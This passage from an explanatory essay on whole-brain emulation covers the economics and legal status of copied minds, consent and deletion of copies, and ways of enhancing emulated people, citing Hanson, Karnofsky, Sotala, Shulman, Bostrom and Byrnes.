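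Some work would still call for a particular person. A family might want their grandmother rather than a convincing imitation. A company might want its founder's judgement on a question she never wrote about, or readers might want a novelist to finish a series himself. Hanson suggests that some rich customers will keep paying for real people to serve and entertain them, though they may not accept a copy as real. Some famous singers already charge far more than $40,000 for a private concert, so an emulated star could pay for the hardware at current prices.

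Copying limits even this market, because a singer who can give a thousand private concerts at once is no longer scarce. Hanson thinks people in such a world could easily meet a celebrity but would struggle to get the celebrity to remember them. A customer who wanted to be remembered would probably have to pay extra to meet a copy who goes on living afterward.

### Freedom and control

Karnofsky is more interested in who would control the world emulated people lived in than in how they would earn a living. He assumes they would be conscious, and defends this in *Digital People FAQ* by imagining that someone replaces his neurons one at a time with electronic devices that send the same signals. His behaviour would never change, so he could never remark that his experience was fading, and he concludes that it wouldn't fade. The argument is strongest against the idea that consciousness would gradually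 dim without the person noticing. It won't convince people who think consciousness depends on what a brain is made of, because they can accept that behaviour would stay the same.

If Karnofsky is right, emulated people could have much better lives than anyone has now. The software could leave out disease, hunger and severe pain, and make violence impossible by never transmitting the sensation of a punch. People could also test life choices by experiment. Someone unsure whether to take up meditation could have a copy try it for several years at high speed, then compare that copy with one who hadn't. Social scientists rarely get such a clean comparison, because any two living people differ in many other ways.

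The same control could make emulated people's lives far worse if the law left every decision to the server's owner. An abusive owner could publish a person's file, letting anyone with a large enough computer run and mistreat copies. Victims couldn't run away and might not know how many copies of themselves existed.

Karnofsky also worries about what he calls lock-in. An emulated ruler need not die, and one who controlled the software could program it to return the whole society, including its citizens' minds, to an earlier state whenever someone else was about to take power. A better government could use the same technique to prevent anyone from becoming a dictator. He doesn't predict which would happen, but he thinks the initial rules might determine it permanently.

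Expensive hardware would make these dangers smaller at first. If each emulated person needed half a billion dollars' worth of chips, a tyrant couldn't oppress very many of them, and a government could keep track of every computer large enough to run one. That protection would weaken as computing became cheaper.

### Consent, ownership and deletion

Hanson lists four possible legal positions for a copied worker. They might exist illegally, be the property of their maker or another owner, be free but subject to "eviction" if they couldn't pay for their hardware, or be free but in debt to a lender who could repossess them. He argues that slavery would bring owners little profit, because free workers would already accept wages close to the cost of running them. But this would not protect someone whose owner was cruel or had stolen a valuable skill. For these reasons, Hanson expects most emulated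 people to fear the theft of their minds.

A free emulated worker on subsistence wages isn't very secure either. If she falls behind on the rent for her hardware, its owner can stop running her, which would be more like death than eviction. If her file were saved, she could be run again, but only if someone chose to pay for it.

In Karnofsky's well-regulated world, copies have their own rights and owe their creators nothing. People may copy themselves only if they can guarantee the copy a reasonably long life. If that meant the same prepaid contract as for a newly scanned person, lasting until 100 years after the original's birth, a 40-year-old would have to buy 60 years of computing for each copy. At $40,000 an hour, each copy would cost about $21 billion, so the plumber in Hanson's example could not make a thousand copies every morning.

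Slow retirement might avoid this problem. Karnofsky and Hanson both suggest that a copy who finishes a task could keep living at very low speed. If the cost fell in proportion to speed, as Hanson expects, running a copy for 60 years at a thousandth of normal speed would cost about $21 million, though the copy would experience only 22 days.

Whether deleting a short-lived copy, or "spur", harms anyone depends partly on what the copy loses. Hanson compares it to taking a drug at the start of a party that will prevent you from remembering the evening. Few people at such a party think they are about to die. Shulman similarly compares it to a night of heavy drinking. Hanson predicts that emulated people would come to see the end of a spur as forgetting because that attitude would help them succeed, but he doesn't claim that it is philosophically correct. An employer who copied only people who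 didn't mind deletion would have a contented workforce whether or not deletion harmed them.

The comparison with forgetting also becomes less convincing the longer a copy lives. A copy deleted after an hour loses little that the original doesn't still have, but after five years it may have friends the original has never met and a project nobody else could finish.

Consent raises a similar difficulty. A person agrees to the plan in the morning on behalf of every copy, and each copy remembers agreeing. But only some of them will be deleted, and a copy due for deletion that afternoon has a reason to change her mind that she didn't have in the morning. A contract binding her to the plan would give her past self a power over her life that most legal systems don't allow anyone to sell. Karnofsky's rules give emulated people the right to end their own lives on request, but a copy facing deletion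 needs the right to refuse it.

Copying would also complicate voting and legal liability. A candidate with enough money could make 10,000 copies of herself before an election. Hanson thinks one vote per emulated person would work badly, and suggests weighting votes by the speed at which each person runs. This would stop a candidate from gaining votes by splitting the same hardware among many slow copies, but it would require intrusive monitoring and give the most votes to whoever could afford the most computing. He also expects clans to share legal liability, so a copy could be held liable for a crime that another committed long after the two had separated.

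## Enhancing emulated people

Enhancing an emulated person means changing their mind so that it can have thoughts that were beyond it before. Running them faster gives them more time to think, and copying them puts more people to work on a problem, but neither makes them cleverer. For example, most adults can hold only about four separate items in mind at once. A person running a thousand times faster would still have that limit, and so would each of a thousand copies.

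### Why software makes experiments easier

In an emulation, every voltage and synapse strength is a number that a program can read, change and later restore. Koene (2011) expected this access to let people modify a mind gradually and tentatively, checking each change.

Copies would also make experiments far more sensitive. Suppose a change raises scores on an intelligence test by two points. People's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so an ordinary trial would need about 880 people with the change and 880 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Copies started from one saved state differ only through chance events during the test. If those events produced a standard deviation of three points, about 35 copies in each group would give the same chance of detecting the effect. At the 2026 memo's price of $40,000 an hour, an eight-hour test of 70 copies would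 cost about $22 million.

The result might apply only to the person tested. Shulman expects some improvements to depend on one person's quirks and others to work for unrelated people.

### Adjusting chemistry and mood

The easiest changes would imitate drugs. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) discusses this among several possibilities. Caffeine, for example, works mainly by blocking receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up during the day and makes people sleepy. A programmer could weaken those receptors in only one brain region, then restore them a second later.

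Simulated drugs would work only if the emulation includes the receptors they act on. A model made of point neurons, with no neuromodulators, needs less computing power but gives such drugs nothing to act on. Some simplifications that make an emulation practical to run would therefore remove the easiest ways to improve it.

Drugs would probably make emulated people only slightly more intelligent. In a 2020 analysis by Carl Roberts and colleagues, which pooled trials of stimulants in healthy adults, methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance by about a fifth of a standard deviation, equivalent to three IQ points, and modafinil by about half as much. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought it implausible that any chemical could make a healthy person dramatically more intelligent, because thinking depends on a delicate balance of many factors.

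Mood might change much more. Qualia Computing's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017) quotes Bostrom's argument that the digital equivalents of drugs or surgery could easily adjust how pleasant an emulated person's experience was. Nobody could then infer from long working hours that emulated workers were miserable. But an employer could use the same adjustment to make a worker content with conditions they would otherwise refuse.

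### Staying alert

Restarting a worker from a rested saved state loses whatever they have learned since. Sotala describes editing out the neural effects of boredom and fatigue instead. This is harder than blocking a receptor once, because cells adapt. Rats that consume caffeine for weeks grow extra adenosine receptors, and a faithful emulation would adapt in a similar way. Engineers would have to keep correcting the emulation's state or switch off the adaptation.

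Fatigue and boredom also have uses. Sleep helps the brain turn new memories into lasting ones, so a person who never slept might learn less. Boredom makes people abandon unproductive work.

Sotala warns of a worse outcome, wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it only seems to be achieving its goals. His example is an emulated person who stops grieving for dead friends by creating a delusion that they are alive. Afterwards, the person may not want to be cured. One safeguard would be to give an unaltered copy of the person the power to reverse the change.

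### Adding memory and links to software

Giving an emulated person direct access to a calculator or a search engine would help less than it sounds. Bostrom makes this point about brain implants, noting that the eye already sends the brain about ten million bits a second and that the hard part is making sense of them. Perfect memory raises a similar problem. Software could record everything a person saw, but they would have to search the recording like an archive unless someone knew how to write it into their synapses. It would be simpler to start a copy saved last year and ask what it remembered.

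A new mental ability would be worth more. Sotala discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", a brain region for understanding computer code. The visual cortex recognises an object as blue whether the light on it is yellow or red. A codic cortex would similarly recognise that two programs do the same job, even if one uses a loop and the other calls itself.

There is some evidence that brains can learn to use new kinds of input. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) cites an experiment by Gerald Jacobs and colleagues on mice, which normally have only two kinds of colour receptor. Mice given the gene for a human light-sensitive pigment learned to distinguish colours that ordinary mice can't. Sotala and Valpola propose connecting people to an "exocortex", an artificial extension that follows the same rules as the cortex. They expect the brain and exocortex to take at least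 days, and more likely months or years, to learn to work together.

### Adding neurons

Bostrom and Sandberg suggested in 2009 that anyone planning an enhancement should ask why evolution hasn't already made it. Evolution was limited in adding neurons because the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, but neither limit applies to an emulation. Evolution could have adjusted the level of a neurotransmitter much more easily, so the fact that it hasn't suggests that the change has drawbacks.

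Sotala notes that larger brains tend to go with higher intelligence, both among people and across species. The link among people is weak. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24, so brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in test scores. The location of the neurons matters too. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in its cerebellum.

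New neurons would also need connections, which no scan could supply. They would have to learn their role from the rest of the brain, as an infant's neurons do, but an adult brain already has established patterns of activity. Nearly all of the brain's synapses are in the neocortex, so doubling the neocortex would almost double the 20,000 chips needed in the memo's central case.

### Joining minds

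The two halves of a brain communicate through the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million axons. When surgeons cut it to treat epilepsy, the halves can behave in some ways like separate minds. Conversely, Sotala and Valpola propose that two people's brains could become one mind if there were enough connections between them. They think this would take at least millions of connections, while the implant they cite for comparison had 96 electrodes.

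Software removes that obstacle, because connecting one of Albert's neurons to one of Bob's is no different from connecting two of Albert's. If 250 million axons each fired ten times a second and each spike took four bytes to send, the traffic would be 80 gigabits a second, which one fast network cable can carry. An economist joined to a physicist might notice a parallel between their subjects that neither would have thought to ask the other about.

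The harder problem is choosing which neurons to connect, since two adults store the same idea in different patterns. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are Canadian twins, born in 2006, who are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their brains. Their family and doctors report that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels. But their brains developed together, and nobody knows whether two people connected as adults could learn to do the same.

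Copies of one person would be easier to join, because each neuron in one copy still has a counterpart in the other. If two copies started with synapse strengths W and changed them by ΔA and ΔB during a day apart, engineers could try setting the merged brain's strengths to W + ΔA + ΔB. Sotala and Valpola suggest combining synaptic changes in much this way. Machine-learning researchers have had some success averaging networks that started from the same trained model. If such merging worked for brains, Hanson's assumption that copies can never merge would be wrong, at least for short separations. After longer separations, the two sets of changes would be more likely to interfere.

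Some people would refuse to join minds even if they safely could, because a partner might see their secrets or turn out to want something different. Sotala and Valpola add that an enemy could sabotage a group by building a flawed mind and sending it to join.

### The understanding dilemma

How much anyone could improve an emulation would depend on how well they understood it. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes imagines a perfect emulation of a clever, kind person, stored as a file that nobody can interpret. Random changes to the file mostly break the emulation. He thinks this would be a great result for safety, because people could run the emulation but do nothing else with it.

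He doesn't expect such a file, because he thinks builders will have to understand the brain first. Their emulation would then have parts that people could recognise and alter. Someone might train a version with ten times as many cortical neurons, or replace its innate drives with a single one, to maximise a company's share price. The result could be much more capable than the original person and have none of the human motives that made emulation attractive.

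The dilemma is less severe for mild changes. Doctors used drugs for centuries without knowing how they worked, and an emulation with labelled receptors would allow the same approach. Trial and error could go somewhat further. Shulman expects most alterations to leave copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few to make them more productive. Adding a useful brain region or joining two strangers' minds would almost certainly require understanding how the brain works. Byrnes's warning therefore applies to the changes that could offer the most.

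### Testing changes on people

Even mild chemical changes can alter someone's character. In a 2010 study of about 3,000 people with Parkinson's disease, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found that 17 per cent of those taking drugs that mimic dopamine had a problem such as compulsive gambling or shopping, compared with 7 per cent of the others. A similar change to an emulated person might improve their test scores but ruin their judgement. The 2026 memo argues that making someone much smarter would be a far larger intervention than any such drug.

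Effects that appear slowly would be expensive to find. Following 70 copies through a year of their own time would cost about $5 billion at the memo's lowest price of $8,000 per hour of experience. If the copies ran at five times normal speed, that year would take about ten weeks.

A failed test might also harm someone. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) holds that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. If so, a copy that spent an hour in terror would have suffered, even if the experimenters then deleted it. A search through thousands of alterations, most of them harmful, could cause such suffering thousands of times.

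Careful selection would reduce some of these risks. Shulman recommends choosing, testing and cultivating early emulations for benevolence, so that later changes start from a good character. Experimenters could also begin with changes that drugs already produce safely in living people, make them in small steps, and stop as soon as a copy asked.

The subject's own judgement is valuable because they may notice something feels wrong before any test shows it. But a change can also impair their ability to notice. In a 2003 study, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited volunteers to six hours' sleep a night for two weeks. By the end, the volunteers did as badly on some tests as people who had missed a whole night's sleep, yet rated themselves only slightly sleepy. An unaltered copy would be a better judge. It should compare each new version with the original, since many small changes could add up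 to someone the original would have rejected.

These precautions take time, and Shulman warns that competition may force workers to accept changes that raise their output but risk driving them insane or altering their values.

### Running a smaller network

Engineers might also make an emulated person much cheaper to run through distillation, which means training a smaller network to imitate the full emulation. In the memo's central case, the full emulation needs about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, 600 times Carlsmith's estimate for matching a brain's abilities. The smaller network could also use fast matrix multiplication, which brain models can't. In the best case, a handful of H100s might be enough, and the cost would fall from $40,000 an hour to around $10.

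A person's memories might take up little storage. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used memory tests to estimate that people retain about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, over a lifetime. But his figure covers only what such tests can detect, and much of a person's character may consist of reactions that the person couldn't describe.

Training on behaviour alone would be slow. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, so someone who talked for 16 hours a day would produce only about 100 megabytes a year. Recording activity inside the emulation would provide far more data. *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, a proposal on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, would train a separate network for each brain region. Each network would learn to reproduce its region's data, and together they would have to match signals from the whole brain, such as electrical recordings from the scalp. Engineers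 could then replace a brain one region at a time.

Distillation usually loses something. DistilBERT, a language model from 2019, is 40 per cent smaller than the model it imitates and keeps 97 per cent of its score on a set of language tests, but that average doesn't show what was lost. In a person, it might be a memory that comes to mind once in ten years, or the way they respond to a death in the family. The memo suggests that engineers could probably distil the next few seconds of behaviour with little computation, but capturing how someone changes over years might require running the full emulation for years to supply the data.

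### Whether it would be the same person

People who want to enhance themselves, rather than just create someone cleverer, need to know whether they would survive the process. On the biological view of identity, a person is a living animal, so the original dies in the scan and the emulation is someone else. On the further-fact view, identity depends on something beyond the body and psychology, such as a soul, so no test of memory or character can show whether the person survived. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation kills the person, while 27 per cent favoured survival.

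The psychological view is the most favourable to enhancement. Shulman quotes Derek Parfit's version, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people at different times are psychologically connected if direct links, such as memories and intentions, join them. They are continuous if an overlapping chain of strong connections joins them. Parfit counted a connection as strong if it included at least half of the links that normally hold from one day to the next.

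Suppose each enhancement preserves 90 per cent of those links. After seven enhancements, only 48 per cent of the original links remain, so the last version is no longer strongly connected to the first. But each version is strongly connected to the one before, so continuity is preserved. Ordinary people change in the same way between the ages of eight and eighty. Someone who cares only about continuity could accept any number of enhancements, while someone who values the direct links has a reason to go slowly or stop early.

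Chalmers (2014) thinks in *Mind Uploading* that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely. They might replace the brain's parts gradually, or scan the brain and then enhance the emulation. Gradual replacement should worry fewer people, because the person never stops and restarts as a copy.

Some psychological theories also require that a person have only one successor. Keeping an unaltered copy running is good safety practice, but under these theories the copy would have a better claim to be the original, so the enhanced version would count as someone new. Merging raises a similar problem when two people become one. Sotala and Valpola imagine Albert and Bob joining to become "Albob", who remembers both lives. Under some theories Albob is both men, and under others he is a new person who replaced them.

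Parfit concluded that identity isn't what matters. He thought that if the enhanced person carries on the original's memories and projects, it makes little difference whether anyone calls them the same person.

### Embryo selection and brain implants

People could also try to improve biological brains, for example through embryo selection. Bostrom estimates that, with complete knowledge of the common genetic variants that affect intelligence, choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points, and choosing the best of 100 would add about 19. Using the genetic data available in 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting from a typical set of embryos would add only about 2.5 points.

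| Route | Time before it could matter | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting from ten embryos | 20 to 25 years for the children to grow up | 2.5 to 11.5 IQ points |
| Five rounds of selection, using eggs and sperm grown from stem cells | New technology, then at least 20 years | Up to 65 points |
| Brain implants | Patients already use them | Restored movement or speech; little so far for healthy people |
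| Emulation with simulated drugs | Soon after the first emulation | Probably a few points |
| Emulation with new brain regions | Later, after long testing | Unknown, possibly very large |

Implants carry surgical risks that few healthy people would accept for a small benefit. Bostrom cites a study of Parkinson's patients in which deep brain implants reduced verbal fluency and memory. Embryo selection is safer and closer to practical use, but a child born in 2027 will not turn 20 until 2047. Emulation would also arrive late, though an improvement that worked for one emulated adult could reach others immediately.

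### Keeping pace with AI

Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that enhancing biological people would not let them keep up with machines. He expected smarter people to build superior machines sooner, but he still favoured enhancement because more competent people would then oversee the transition.

Enhanced emulations have more room to grow than biological brains, but they would probably fall behind AGI too. They would start late, since AGI is likely to arrive before the first emulation. AI developers can also discard a poor method entirely, whereas an emulated person can't replace their way of thinking so freely and remain the same person. To show how much better methods can help, Sotala cites a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from better hardware and about 43,000 from better algorithms.

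In the comments on his essay, Byrnes gives a reason the gap might be smaller. He suggests that the brain's learning algorithm, efficiently rewritten for computers, might be close to the best possible. Further changes, such as removing the sense of smell or adjusting motivations, might then yield less than a tenfold improvement for the same computing power. The memo argues instead that purpose-built AI should do far better, because evolution worked with slow cells and limited chemistry. Even if Byrnes is right, AI could use more chips, and nobody would need to test whether it remained a particular person.

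An emulated person could also keep up by attaching AI systems to their mind. But if those systems did 99 per cent of the thinking, the person would be much like a manager with very able staff. A biological person with an AI assistant can get most of that advantage without being scanned.

Enhanced people would have a better chance if governments halted AI development and allowed emulation to continue. But a person with ten times the usual cortex might be as hard to predict or restrain as the AI that governments had stopped, so governments would have to decide whether to restrict enhancement too.
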